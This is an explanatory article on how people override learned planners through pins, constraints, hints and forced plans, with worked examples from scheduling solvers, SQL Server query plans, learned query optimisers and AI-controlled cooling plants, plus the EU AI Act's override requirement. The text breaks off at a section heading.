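# Human overrides of learned planners: pinned decisions, constraints, and their effects on performance and safety

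## What learned planners are and how people fix parts of their plans

A planner is the part of a computer system that decides what to do over a period of time. It may set the order of a delivery van's stops, a week of shop prices or the path of a robot's arm. Engineers wrote the early planners entirely by hand, as rules and descriptions of the world. Many current ones are *learned planners*, which choose actions or plans using a model or policy fitted, in whole or in part, to data.

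People seldom leave such a component entirely alone. A manager changes one of the prices, or an engineer forbids a range of temperatures. Both are *overrides*, meaning human acts that make the system carry out something other than what its planner would have chosen. The term applies whether the person knows something missing from the data or is mistaken.

### How a planner chooses

Most planners generate candidate plans, predict how good each one would be, and pick the one with the best predicted outcome. Many then carry out only the first part of the plan, observe what happened, and plan again.

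Engineers can replace any stage of this loop with a learned component. A learned predictive model forecasts the effects of an action, such as how far a room will cool if a pump slows down. A learned value estimate skips the forecast and scores a plan or situation directly. A *policy* is a rule, usually learned, that maps each situation to an action. It can replace the search entirely because it produces an action without comparing alternatives.

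*When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models* (Chen, 2026) describes a small research system for PushT, a simulated task in which a pusher must slide a block to a goal position and angle, then finish in the right place itself. One learned network encodes camera images as lists of numbers, and another predicts the encoding that a sequence of movements will lead to. The system scores each plan by the squared distance between the predicted end point and the encoded goal image, so a lower score is better. A third network, with only 1,505 parameters, repeatedly adjusts the movements to lower the score. The system keeps the lowest-scoring plan it has found, executes five commands, takes new images, and starts again from what remains of the old plan. It compares plans using only these predictions and does not measure whether the block will actually reach the goal.

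### Where an override acts

Overrides differ mainly in where they enter this loop. The earliest are limits that a person sets before the search begins. A *hard constraint* is a limit that every plan must satisfy, such as that no driver works more than nine hours. The *feasible set* is the set of plans that satisfy all pins and hard constraints.

A *hint* is a human preference that shifts the planner's choice without binding it. Developers often build hints as penalties. Timefold's *Non-disruptive replanning*, part of the manual for a scheduling solver, gives the example of a conference timetable in which moving a talk from its published slot carries a 1,000-point penalty. The solver will still move the talk if the rest of the timetable improves by at least 1,000 points, or if the move reduces the violation of hard constraints.

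Limits can conflict, which may leave the feasible set empty. With ten simultaneous shifts and nine employees, no plan can fill every shift without double-booking somebody. According to Timefold's *Responding to change*, the solver by default fills all the shifts anyway and breaks hard constraints. A developer who would rather leave a shift empty has to build in that option. The score shows that the plan is infeasible, so a program can catch the problem if somebody wrote a check for it. Without that check, the limit becomes a *dropped override*, which is a pin, limit or instruction that the system stops applying without telling the person who set it.

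Even finding out that no plan exists can be hard. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, studied systems that mix discrete steps with continuous quantities such as a water level. Planning for these systems is undecidable in general, so no procedure can settle every case. When a planner returns no plan, the problem may have no solution, or the planner may have failed to find one. Sarwar's framework therefore tries separately to prove that no plan exists, by computing which states the system could reach within a bounded number of steps.

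A *pin* fixes one part of a plan at a given value and leaves the planner to choose the rest. Because the pin applies during the search, the planner can adjust the other parts to fit it. Editing the plan after the search changes only the edited part. For example, if a manager raises one price after the software has finished, the price of the nearest substitute stays the same, even if the software would have moved both together.

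In some systems, the planner also stops so that a person can answer a question, then adds the answer to the plan. The answer is an override only if it changes what the planner would have done, so confirming the leading candidate does not count.

| Form of override | What the planner can still adjust | Where people use it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit set before the search | Everything inside the limit | Operators' bounds on a learned controller for a cooling plant; built-in rules in self-driving cars; standing limits on AI agents |
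| Pin during the search | Everything except the fixed part | Forced query plans in databases; fixed waypoints in a robot's path; users' edits to an AI agent's list of steps |
| Replacement of the output | Nothing, until it next plans | Managers who change an algorithm's prices or stock orders; people who replace a learning agent's actions |
| Answer to a question | Whatever the answer leaves open | Remote staff who answer queries from self-driving cars |

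People may also override a planner while it is still learning. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a reward, a person may replace dangerous actions throughout training. The training data then include the results of the replacement actions. The program may learn to act well with these overrides in place, or it may attribute the reward to the wrong action.

If people add an override only after the system is in use, the planner's model was trained on data that didn't include it. A new limit may confine the planner to kinds of plans that are rare in that data, and its predictions about those plans may be poor.

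### Pinning in scheduling software

The term "pin" comes from software that schedules staff, lectures and vehicles. OptaPlanner, an open-source solver for such problems, first used the word "immovable". Under its older manual, developers of a nurse roster wrote a filter that marked which shift assignments the solver could move. In 2018 Geoffrey De Smet proposed something simpler in a feature request, *boolean locked to pin down immovable entities with @PlanningPin*, saying that almost everybody needed it. His sample code marked a shift with a field named "lockedByHuman". He left open whether to call the feature pinned, locked or immovable, and one edition of the documentation still used the phrase "immovable (AKA pinned)".

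According to OptaPlanner's *Annotation Type PlanningPin*, if a user pins a shift to an employee, the solver will not undo that assignment, "regardless of the constraints". A pin therefore takes precedence over a hard constraint. If a user pins a nurse to a shift that breaks the rule on rest periods, the nurse stays there, and the violation is visible only in the plan's score.

Users of Timefold, OptaPlanner's successor, can also pin a lecture too early. If it has no room or time yet, the solver leaves it without either, according to the documentation. Users can also pin just the start of a list, so that a van's completed stops stay in place while the solver reorders the remaining ones.

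Many pins exist because people have already made plans based on the schedule. Timefold's *Continuous planning* describes a staff rota in which the solver plans twelve days at a time, but the employer publishes only the first four, so that employees can plan around them. The solver normally doesn't change the published days. The later days are still a draft, and the solver can change anything in them that a user hasn't pinned.

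SAP's business software has a feature called "firming" that closely resembles pinning. According to SAP's *Firming Procurement Proposals*, planning runs no longer change a purchase or production proposal once it is firm, and the system automatically firms any proposal that a person creates or edits by hand. So a clerk who only means to fix a typing error in a quantity also sets an override that lasts until somebody removes the firming flag.

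A small mistake can reverse the effect of a pin. *Documentation about PinningFilter is incorrect*, a bug report on OptaPlanner 8.14, reports that the manual told developers to return "true" for an item the solver could move, which contradicted the code. Anyone who followed the manual would have pinned the items they wanted the solver to move and let it move the ones they wanted fixed. The report was marked "minor", and a later version corrected the error.

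Developers write the scoring rules for these solvers, so the solvers alone are not learned planners. If the score includes a learned forecast of demand or travel time, the combination is a learned planner, and a pin overrides a prediction as well as a rule.

### The power to override in EU law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, will require that people be able to override systems the Act classes as high-risk. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply these systems in a form that enables human overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to disregard, override or reverse a system's output and to bring the system to a safe halt. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

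Under a 2026 amending regulation published on EUR-Lex, Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

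Article 14 gives overseers the power to override a system, but using it doesn't always improve the result. A little algebra helps show when it does.

### When an override improves the result

Let V be the true value of a plan, meaning what it delivers when the system carries it out. Let P be the value that the planner predicts. The *model error* e is the difference between the two, e = P − V, so a positive error means that the planner was too optimistic. Call the planner's free choice x and the choice under the override c. Since V = P − e for every plan,

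**V(c) − V(x) = −[P(x) − P(c)] + [e(x) − e(c)]**

The first bracket is the change in the planner's predicted value due to the override. If the planner finds the plan with the highest predicted value, no permitted alternative can exceed it, so P(x) is at least as large as P(c) and the first bracket is never positive. The second bracket is the model error that the override avoids. An override therefore helps only when the error it avoids is larger than the predicted value it loses.

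Suppose the planner predicts a value of 100 for plan A, which is truly worth 70, and 95 for plan B, which is truly worth 90. The planner picks A by default. If a person forces it to pick B, the predicted value falls by 5, but the overestimate falls by 25, from 30 to 5, so the true value rises by 20.

If the errors are swapped, the predictions stay at 100 and 95, but A is worth 95 and B only 65. The predicted loss from forcing B is still 5, but the true loss is 30, because the planner overestimates B by 25 more than it overestimates A.

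The planner's own figures are identical in the two cases, which is a problem for anyone hoping the software will warn them about a bad override. Sarwar's framework for explaining plans shows why. It adds the user's forced choice to the model, has the planner find a new plan, and compares the two plans on measures such as duration or number of steps. This is a useful estimate of what the user would lose by forcing the choice, but it relies on the model, so it supplies only the first bracket and leaves the second unknown.

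The planner's free choice may account for a disproportionate share of the error, because a planner that picks the plan with the highest prediction tends to pick one whose prediction is too high. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives this optimistic bias for decisions that minimise an estimated cost, and traces its name, the optimizer's curse, to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. In experiments that compare treatments, the same effect is called the winner's curse, and *Valuing Winners* (2026) gives several definitions of it.

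A toy example shows how much a planner can overrate the plan it picks. Two plans are each worth 80, and the prediction for each is independently either 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. The planner picks the plan with the higher prediction. Three times in four, at least one prediction is too high, so the chosen plan has a predicted value of 90. Otherwise both predictions are too low, and the predicted value is 70. The average prediction for the chosen plan is therefore 85, which is 5 more than the plan is worth.

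The toy case does not show that people should override more often, because an override helps only if the person knows something about where the errors lie. Someone who always forces the first plan, without looking at the predictions, avoids 5 points of error on average but also gives up 5 points of predicted value. The two cancel because both plans are worth 80. When plans really differ in value and the predictions carry some information about the difference, overriding blindly does worse than following the planner.

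In one scene of Chen's experiment, plans with better scores led to worse outcomes. Four rounds of adjustment produced a plan with a score of 19.7 (lower is better), and the task succeeded after 25 commands. Eight or twelve rounds lowered the score to 10.3, and the task failed. With a different predictive model, the plan that scored 21.7 succeeded and the plan that scored 7.5 failed. A person who had forced the planner to use the worse-scoring plan would have made the task succeed.

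Success did not change in the other seven scenes. Chen does not determine the cause, but names inaccurate predictions and later decisions in the same run among the possible causes. The finding shows that the harmful gap between score and outcome can occur in a working system, but it cannot support an estimate of how common the gap is.

The claim that the first term is never positive assumes the planner has found its own best plan, which is rarely possible in large scheduling problems. Timefold states that more computing time gives a better solution. When the search stops early, a person may spot a plan that the planner would have scored higher, and the override then improves the result overall if the error is no worse. The claim also isn't guaranteed to hold for a policy that acts without comparing candidates.

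Model error includes missing goals as well as bad forecasts. A score that ignores the trouble a changed rota causes employees will overvalue every disruptive rota, even if it predicts staffing levels well. Some of the best overrides may correct for a goal that the person knows about but the score omits.

### Why harm goes unseen

Once the system carries out plan B, nobody learns what plan A would have delivered. In the harmful version of the example, the records show a plan that ran as instructed and returned 65. The system raises no alarm because nothing malfunctioned. This is *silent degradation*, a loss of performance or safety, with no error or warning, caused by an override that the system obeys.

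The same comparison can hide an override's benefits. In the version where the override helps, a manager who compares the 90 that B delivered with the 100 predicted for A will conclude that the override lost 10, when B actually delivered 20 more than A would have. The prediction for the rejected plan is a poor baseline, and the optimizer's curse tends to make it too high.

Comparing days with overrides to days without them is a poor way to judge the overrides. People step in when something looks unusual, such as a storm or a local festival, and those days would have differed from ordinary ones even without an override. If managers override mainly on difficult days, even good overrides will look harmful.

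The remedy is to compare the overridden cases with similar ones, preferably selected at random, in which the planner's choice goes ahead. The average difference between the groups estimates V(c) − V(x) directly, so nobody needs to trust P or know e. To do this, the organisation has to identify the cases in which someone wanted to override the planner, then use the planner's choice in some of them. That may be unacceptable where a wrong plan could injure someone.

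A simulator can avoid this problem because it can run the same moment more than once. Chen replayed eight scenes with two predictive models, which gave 16 starting points, and rebuilt the image history, action history and random state for every run. Chen varied the number of adjustment rounds only for the next planning decision and used eight rounds for every later one. The runs with four, eight and twelve rounds solved 9, 8 and 7 tasks respectively. Because everything before the changed decision was the same, any difference in outcome within a scene must come from that decision and its consequences. However, a simulator is itself a model, and its errors can favour one plan over another.

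The winner's curse also affects trials of override rules. If a firm tests ten rules and keeps the one with the best result, its estimate of that rule's benefit will tend to be too high. *Valuing Winners* distinguishes this bias from regret, the shortfall against the option that was truly best. A firm can pick the best rule, and so have no regret, but still overestimate its benefit. A new trial of the winning rule alone would give a less biased estimate.

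The trial also has to record whether the system applied each override. If the system dropped the overrides, both groups followed the planner's choice, and the result will look the same as if the overrides had been applied but made no difference.

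## Forced query plans in databases

A database query describes what data to return, such as every order from customers in one city, but not how to fetch it. The database could read the whole customer table, use an index (a sorted list like the one at the back of a book), or start from the orders and look up each customer. Every method returns the same rows, but one may take a second and another an hour. The *query optimiser* chooses the method, which is called the query's *execution plan*.

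Administrators can override a database's choice of query plan. Microsoft's database software, SQL Server, records failed overrides, so it is possible to see how it drops an override and what the records leave out.

### How an optimiser chooses a plan

The optimiser first uses statistics about the tables to estimate how many rows each step of a plan will produce. A cost model then converts the row counts into an estimate of the work involved, and the optimiser picks the plan with the lowest estimate of the plans it considers.

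An optimiser's row estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose a table holds a million addresses, of which 1% are in a certain city and 1% have a certain postcode. If the optimiser treats the two conditions as independent, it estimates that 1% of 1%, or 100 rows, meet both. But if the postcode lies entirely within the city, the true figure is 10,000. Microsoft's *Query hints (Transact-SQL)* describes SQL Server hints that change this assumption, but somebody has to know that a query needs one.

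Such errors affect how the database performs a join, the step that matches rows from two tables. A nested-loop join goes through one table row by row and looks up the matches for each row in the other table. A hash join takes time to build a lookup table in memory but then finds each match quickly. Marcus, Negi and colleagues (2020) note in *Bao* that PostgreSQL, an open-source database, often underestimates the number of rows and so chooses a nested loop where another join would be faster.

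Most optimisers use cost models that engineers wrote by hand, so they are not learned planners. Learned systems either replace parts of the optimiser or steer it. Neo, a research system, builds entire plans with a neural network, whereas Bao keeps the existing optimiser and learns which limits to put on it.

### Hints and forced plans

The simplest override is a hint in the query text. If a developer adds the HASH JOIN hint, the optimiser must use hash joins throughout the query, though it can still choose which indexes to read. This kind of hint is a hard constraint, despite its name. Microsoft recommends hints only as a last resort for experienced staff, because the optimiser typically finds the best plan.

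Administrators often can't edit a query because it sits inside an application. SQL Server's Query Store records queries, the plans the database used for them and how they performed, and it lets an administrator attach a hint to a recorded query without changing the application. According to Microsoft, these hints survive restarts and override any in the query text.

The Query Store also allows *plan forcing*, which pins an entire plan. The administrator finds an earlier plan that ran well and gives SQL Server the IDs of the query and the plan. The database then tries to use that plan whenever the query arrives. Microsoft promises only that the resulting plan will be the same or similar. In rare cases the similar plan is much slower, and the administrator has to remove the forced plan.

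Some hints give the optimiser more freedom. In one of Microsoft's examples, a query lists the properties that an estate agent is selling, and agent 101 has far more than the others. SQL Server makes a plan that suits agent 101, then reuses it for agent 4, who has only a few. With the RECOMPILE hint, SQL Server makes a new plan each time the query runs, so the two agents get different plans.

### When the database drops an override

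If an administrator forces a plan that reads a particular index and someone later deletes that index, SQL Server can no longer follow the plan, so it optimises the query in the normal way. The query still returns the right rows, but it uses a plan that the administrator did not choose.

SQL Server reports the failure through an Extended Event, a diagnostic message that administrators see only if they have set up a session to capture it. It also records a failure count and a reason code, in this case NO_INDEX, in the system view sys.query_store_plan. The person who forced the plan won't find out unless they look, so this is a dropped override. Microsoft's sample query for finding these failures searches for plans that are still marked as forced but also have a failure reason, so the mark alone does not prove that the database is using the plan.

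Other overrides fail differently:

| Override | What happens if SQL Server can't apply it | Where the failure appears |
|---|---|---|
| Hint in the query text | The query fails | Error 8622 |
| Query Store hint | The query runs without the hint | sys.query_store_query_hints |
| Forced plan | The optimiser chooses a plan as usual | sys.query_store_plan and an Extended Event |

An impossible hint in the query text therefore stops the query with an error, while one in the Query Store is ignored. The error interrupts the application, but somebody will notice it. Ignoring the hint keeps the application running, though perhaps much more slowly.

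The failure counter for forced plans is also easy to misread. It rises only when SQL Server recompiles the query, not every time the query runs, so a count of 1 could mean thousands of runs on the wrong plan. *NO_PLAN and NO_INDEX* (2016) explains that forcing should resume if somebody restores a missing index, but the old failure values stay in the view.

The failure counter can stay at zero even when the database doesn't use the forced plan. Curated SQL's *Query Store Plan Forcing* quotes a test by Kendra Little, who writes about SQL Server. She forced a "narrow" plan for an update, but the database didn't use it, and the view still showed zero failures and the reason "NONE". The original post, *Attempting to Force a Narrow Plan on an Update with Query Store* (2017), shows that SQL Server compiled a new "wide" plan instead.

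A forced plan can also stop working when a standby server takes over. Microsoft's *Why Database ID Order Matters When Using Query Store to Force Plans* describes this problem for queries that use temporary tables or table variables. If the database has a different ID on the standby server, SQL Server treats the query as new and ignores the forced plan until the original server is primary again.

A failed override can even make a query slower to compile than before. *General Failure Failed Forced Plans in Query Store Cause Even Slower Compile* (2024) describes a bug that starts when an application cancels a query with a forced plan while SQL Server is still compiling it. SQL Server records a failure, and the query then takes longer to compile, potentially without end.

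### A forced plan that works and still does harm

The failure records don't help when SQL Server applies the forced plan exactly as asked. Suppose a nested-loop join takes 1 unit of work per row, and a hash join takes 10,000 units plus 0.01 units per row. At 1,000 rows, the loop takes 1,000 units and the hash join takes 10,010, so an administrator who pins the loop has picked the join that needs about a tenth of the work.

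When the table grows to about 10,100 rows, the two joins take the same number of units, and beyond that the pinned loop is worse. At 1,000,000 rows, the loop takes 1,000,000 units, 50 times the hash join's 20,000.

The query's performance degrades silently. The answers are still correct, and the failure counter stays at zero because the database succeeded in forcing the plan. Even the slowdown looks natural, since the table and the work the query does have both grown a thousandfold. The query's own record doesn't show that the work would only have doubled with a hash join.

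A pin can help just as much when the optimiser's row count is wrong. Suppose the table has 1,000,000 rows but the optimiser estimates 1,000. It will choose the loop, which it expects to cost 1,000 units. Forcing the hash join raises the predicted cost by 9,010 units but lowers the true cost by 980,000, so the error avoided in the value formula is far larger than the predicted loss.

Marcus and colleagues found that disabling nested-loop joins in PostgreSQL made one benchmark query three times faster and another almost 50 times slower.

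Microsoft advises administrators to re-evaluate hints and forced plans whenever the data distribution changes. Microsoft's *Automatic tuning* adds that a manually forced plan should not stay in place forever, but the administrator has to remember the plan and remove it.

### Automatic plan correction

Since 2017, SQL Server has also been able to force plans automatically. If an administrator turns on *automatic plan correction*, the database finds queries that slowed down after their plan changed and forces the last plan that worked well. It does this if the estimated saving is more than 10 seconds of processor time, or if the new plan produces more errors than the old one. To estimate the saving, it multiplies the difference in average processor time by the total number of recorded runs under the two plans. In Microsoft's example, the average rose from 3 to 46 milliseconds and the estimated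 saving was 11.59 seconds, which implies about 270 runs.

An automatic pin is temporary. SQL Server monitors the forced plan and stops forcing it if it is no better than the plan it replaced. Otherwise the pin lasts until the database next compiles the query, for example after an update to the table's statistics. In the join example, such an update would let the optimiser switch to the hash join as the table grew.

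Real slowdowns are hard to tell from ordinary variation. *Query plan regressions got you down* (theSQLSith, 2026), on Microsoft's SQL Server blog, describes two tests. The original compares the average processor times of the two plans and reports a slowdown if they differ by more than three standard deviations. If a query averages 100 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 40, the difference must exceed 120 milliseconds, so the test would miss a new plan that doubled the average to 200.

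The newer method, Welch's t-test, divides the difference by its standard error, √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂), where s is a plan's standard deviation and n its number of runs. With 15 runs of each plan and the same standard deviation of 40, the standard error is about 15 milliseconds. The difference of 100 is almost seven times that, so the test would detect it. The test can begin after three runs of the new plan, while the older method needs 15. It is the default in SQL Server 2025 and Microsoft's cloud databases.

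Both tests can miss the worst cases. The check starts after a certain number of runs have finished, so it counts the fastest runs first. If 15 runs finish within milliseconds while others take minutes or time out, the database may not detect a problem. An optional second check, five minutes after the change of plan, includes more of the slow runs.

Microsoft reports an overall gain from automatic plan correction in tests on hundreds of thousands of databases. Little (2024), in *Automatic Plan Correction Could Be a Great Auto Tuning Feature*, recommends against turning it on because it caused performance problems when she used it in earnest. Both could be right, since the feature could produce an average gain across many databases and still cause serious slowdowns in a few. An administrator worried about a critical query can exclude that query by its ID number, using a procedure Microsoft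 documents, and leave automatic correction on for the rest.

### Bao: learning which hints to use

Bao uses a learned model to choose the hints that an administrator would otherwise set. It has 48 hint sets, each allowing some types of join and table access and forbidding others. For each query, the existing optimiser produces one plan per hint set, and a neural network predicts how long each plan would take. Bao runs one of the plans and records the actual time.

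After every 100 queries, Bao retrains the network on random samples from its 2,000 most recent records. The randomness makes Bao occasionally try plans that a model trained on all the records would reject. This technique, called Thompson sampling, balances trying new plans against reusing ones that have worked.

Marcus and colleagues tested Bao on 5,000 queries to a film database. Compared with PostgreSQL on a large rented machine, Bao cut the bill from $4.60 to $2.20, including the cost of training, and the total time from over six hours to just over three. Against a commercial database, unnamed for licensing reasons, the reduction was only about 20%. Much of the gain over PostgreSQL came from the slowest queries. On a smaller machine, the time within which 99% of queries finished fell from 130 seconds to under 20.

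Even the best single hint set for the whole workload, which banned nested-loop joins, performed significantly worse than PostgreSQL with no hints, so an administrator who applied it to every query would have slowed the database down.

In a test on 113 queries that it had not seen in training, Bao still made three slower than they were under PostgreSQL's own plans, each by less than 3 seconds, while it made ten faster by more than 20 seconds each. Every query had at least one hint set that beat PostgreSQL's plan, so Bao failed to pick a better available option in those three cases.

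In another experiment, Marcus and colleagues added a hint set to Bao that gave the best possible plan for an hour and very slow plans after that. Bao chose it more than 95% of the time during the first hour, then quickly stopped using it, whereas an administrator's pin would have stayed in place.

Bao has to run a bad plan to learn that it is bad, which may be too risky for a critical query. Engineers can write a rule that stops Bao from using a particular hint set. Marcus and colleagues never needed such a rule in their experiments, so the results don't show how well one would work.

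Limiting Bao's model to 48 choices makes it learn faster but also limits how good it can get. With a stable mix of queries, Neo, which can build any valid plan, overtook PostgreSQL after 24 hours and overtook Bao after 65 hours. When the mix kept changing, Neo took 42 hours to overtake PostgreSQL and did not catch up with Bao within the 72-hour test.

### Steering the optimiser at Microsoft

*Deploying a Steered Query Optimizer in Production at Microsoft* (Zhang, Interlandi and colleagues, 2022) describes the use of hints in SCOPE, a Microsoft system that processes data on hundreds of thousands of machines. Its optimiser has 256 rules, and users can turn many of them on or off with hints. On any given day, up to 9% of jobs have such hints, even though finding a good one takes expert knowledge and a lot of trial and error.

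An earlier Microsoft study tried to automate the search. For each job, it generated 1,000 random combinations of rules and test-ran the ten most promising. Some jobs took up to 90% less time, but the search took a lot of computation, and if a job slowed down, engineers could hardly tell which rule had caused it.

The newer system, QO-Advisor, changes only one rule per job. A learned model suggests the change, and the optimiser estimates the cost of the resulting plan. If the estimate is lower than the original plan's, QO-Advisor runs the job in a test environment, as far as its budget allows. A second model then uses the amount of data read and written to predict the reduction in total time spent on processing, reading and writing data. If the predicted reduction is at least 10%, the change becomes a hint for future runs of the recurring job.

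The test runs are necessary because the optimiser's cost estimates are poor. Across 950 jobs, Zhang and colleagues found no real correlation between improvements in estimated cost and running time, and over 40% of the jobs with large estimated improvements ran slower. The estimates still helped avoid terrible plans. When the team ignored them and changed rules at random, some plans were so slow that the test runs, which normally take less than half a day, hadn't finished after three days.

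In a trial on 70 jobs, QO-Advisor cut total processing time by 14.3% and total running time by 8.9%, but about 20% of the jobs took up to 45% longer to run. Zhang and colleagues warn that if even 1% of SCOPE's jobs got slower, complaints could overwhelm the product team. QO-Advisor's hints typically apply to around 5% of jobs, so if a fifth of those slowed down, about 1% of all jobs would be slower.

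Some of those slowdowns may be noise. When the team ran jobs ten times with the default rules, more than 90% of them varied in running time by more than 5%. The team that built the system also ran the trial, which covered only one workload on one day. Both this trial and the Bao experiments took place before the end of 2021, so neither shows how often newer learned optimisers slow queries down.

Microsoft turned QO-Advisor on by default for that workload in November 2021. Engineers can make it more cautious by requiring a larger predicted saving before it adds a hint. The team limited QO-Advisor to one rule change per job partly so that engineers would have only one rule to change back if a job still got slower.

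## Operators' limits on a learned controller for cooling plants

A bad setting in a cooling plant can overheat a building or wear out an expensive machine, so operators set limits before they let a learned planner control the plant. DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building management systems, tested one such planner, BCOOLER, on two commercial sites. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) report that BCOOLER had to respect 83 limits, some of which turned out to be wrong.

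### How a cooling plant works

Large buildings often cool their air by blowing it past pipes of cold water. The air warms the water, and machines called chillers cool it again. The chillers pass the heat to a second loop of water, the condenser water, which carries it to cooling towers outside.

Each machine has setpoints, which are target values such as 44°F (about 7°C) for the water leaving a chiller. In most plants, a program sets these values and turns machines on and off according to fixed rules. Engineers write the rules from experience and basic physics, but rules that are efficient in all conditions are hard to write because the settings affect one another. For example, running the cooling towers harder uses more electricity in the towers but makes the condenser water colder, so the chillers use less. The best balance depends on the weather, the demand for cooling and the number of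 machines running.

### Google's data centres

In 2016, DeepMind and Google developed a system that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres, and managers decided whether to apply each recommendation. The system saved around 40% of the energy used for cooling, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that a 2018 paper criticised this claim because it was not peer reviewed or reproducible.

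Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the operators complained that applying the recommendations by hand took too much effort. Google then gave the system direct control of cooling in several data centres. Nobody approved each action any more, so the operators relied on limits they had written in advance.

Every five minutes, the system's neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use. The system drops any action in which it has low confidence and checks the others against the operators' list of safety limits. The data centre's own control system then checks the chosen action against a separate set of limits. Operators can also return the plant to fixed rules at any time.

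Gamble and Gao say that the team deliberately confined the system to a narrow operating range, giving up some possible savings for safety, but they don't say how much. Compared with performance before AI control, cooling efficiency was 12% better at launch and around 30% better nine months later. This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the controller's effect from the effects of other changes at the data centres. The difference between the 40% and 30% figures doesn't show how much the narrow range reduced savings either, because the figures come from different systems and periods.

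### How BCOOLER chooses its settings

BCOOLER uses an algorithm similar to the one in Google's data centres. Every five minutes, it takes in 50 features, such as temperatures, flow rates and which machines are on. The team selected these from 176 available measurements. BCOOLER then has about a minute to choose 12 settings to try to minimise the plant's energy use. At one site, these included the temperature setpoints of three chillers, the flow of condenser water, and the number of pumps and cooling towers to run.

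It works in four steps:

1. BCOOLER generates up to about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy every limit on the settings themselves. It builds up each combination one setting at a time and removes forbidden values as it goes. Most of the values it tries are close to the current ones.
2. Ten neural networks predict what each candidate would do over the next 15 minutes. They predict the average power use, plus the highest or lowest value of each sensor reading that has a limit.
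3. BCOOLER discards every candidate whose pessimistic prediction breaks one of the limits on readings.
4. In 95% of decisions, BCOOLER picks the remaining candidate with the lowest pessimistic estimate of energy use. In the other 5%, it picks at random, favouring candidates that look promising but uncertain, to collect data about them.

The pessimism comes from disagreement among the ten networks. They have the same structure, but each starts from different random weights and receives the data in a different order. For a reading with an upper limit u, BCOOLER keeps a candidate only if

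**μ + σ ≤ u**

where μ is the average of the ten predictions and σ is their standard deviation. Suppose the limit is 45°F. If the networks predict a maximum of 44.6°F with a standard deviation of 0.3°F, the total is 44.9°F and the candidate stays. If the standard deviation is 0.6°F, the total is 45.2°F and BCOOLER discards it.

BCOOLER also adds the standard deviation to the predicted energy use. A candidate with a prediction of 300 kilowatts and a standard deviation of 20 ranks below one with a prediction of 310 and a standard deviation of 5. This reduces the optimizer's curse, since a candidate is less likely to be chosen just because a few networks underestimate its energy use. It doesn't help when all ten networks make the same error, because the standard deviation is then small.

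In early versions of BCOOLER, the networks all made the same mistake: their predictions often stayed the same when the settings changed. The historical data came from the rule-based controller, which had kept many settings the same throughout, so the networks could predict energy use well from the weather and the demand for cooling. A limit on a future temperature is useless with such a model because the prediction is the same for every candidate, so either all of them pass or all of them fail.

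The team found the problem by changing one setting at a time in the model and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling engineers expected. They then gave the networks fewer inputs and made sure these included the settings that mattered most. This wasn't enough for some effects, such as that of the condenser water pumps, so the team trained the networks only on data from BCOOLER's own decisions, even though the rule-based controller had produced about ten times as much. Some of these changes increased the average prediction error, but the team accepted that because the networks now predicted the effects of the settings better.

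### Limits on settings and limits on readings

Fifty-nine of BCOOLER's 83 limits were *action constraints*, which restrict the settings it can request. For example, a chiller's setpoint may not exceed 42°F. The software can check these rules before it sends anything to the plant, so it can guarantee that BCOOLER never requests a forbidden setting.

The other 24 were *observation constraints*, which limit what the sensors will read afterwards. One example is a rule that the supply water must stay at or below 45°F. The reading depends on the weather and the demand for cooling as well as the settings, so BCOOLER can only predict it. An observation constraint is therefore a hard constraint on the prediction, and the real temperature stays within the limit only if the prediction is right.

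Luo and colleagues considered using penalties instead, which would have let the controller break these limits when doing so saved enough energy. But someone would have had to decide how many kilowatt-hours a degree was worth, and the team found it very hard to get specific values.

An engineer's choice between the two types of limit matters, as in a case where two sensors were badly calibrated. The main supply sensor had an upper limit of 45°F, and a sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher. When the chiller's setpoint was 45°F, the main sensor read 43°F, which was colder than necessary. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main sensor to 45°F.

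An action constraint that capped the chiller's setpoint at 45°F would have blocked this adjustment. The plant would have kept making water that was too cold, while the cap appeared to work perfectly. The observation constraint, however, relies on the main sensor. If that sensor had been the faulty one and read 2°F too low, the water would have been at 47°F while the records showed 45°F.

### What the live tests measured

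The first site was a university, where BCOOLER controlled a chiller plant that cooled several buildings. The second was a commercial building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Each test lasted three months, and BCOOLER and the rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran the plant every second Monday, every second Tuesday and so on.

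The team discarded the first two hours after each changeover so that one controller's effects didn't count towards the other's results. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the rule-based controller at the first site and 13% less at the second. The team had tuned the rule-based controllers before the tests, so BCOOLER might save more in an average plant.

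This design is much stronger than a before-and-after comparison. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, reviewed 104 papers on field tests of advanced heating and cooling controllers and judged that 71% of the tests used methods that could give unreliable estimates. In the reliable tests in commercial buildings, the controllers cut costs by an average of 13%, weighted by test length. BCOOLER's savings are in the same range, although they are savings in energy rather than cost.

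BCOOLER saved less when the weather was hot and the demand for cooling was high. Luo and colleagues suggest that the machines were then running close to full capacity, which left the controller few good alternatives. An operator's limits could reduce the savings in the same way by ruling out some of the controller's options.

The team compared BCOOLER, with all its limits in place, against the rule-based controller, so the tests don't show how much the limits reduced BCOOLER's performance. To measure the effect of one limit, the team would have had to test BCOOLER with and without it, a comparison called an ablation.

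Luo and colleagues ran no ablations because weather, demand and machine condition kept changing, so each version would have needed a long run. Testing all 83 limits one after another at one site, for three months each, would take more than 20 years. So nobody knows which limits prevented harm and which only wasted energy.

### When the limits left nothing to choose

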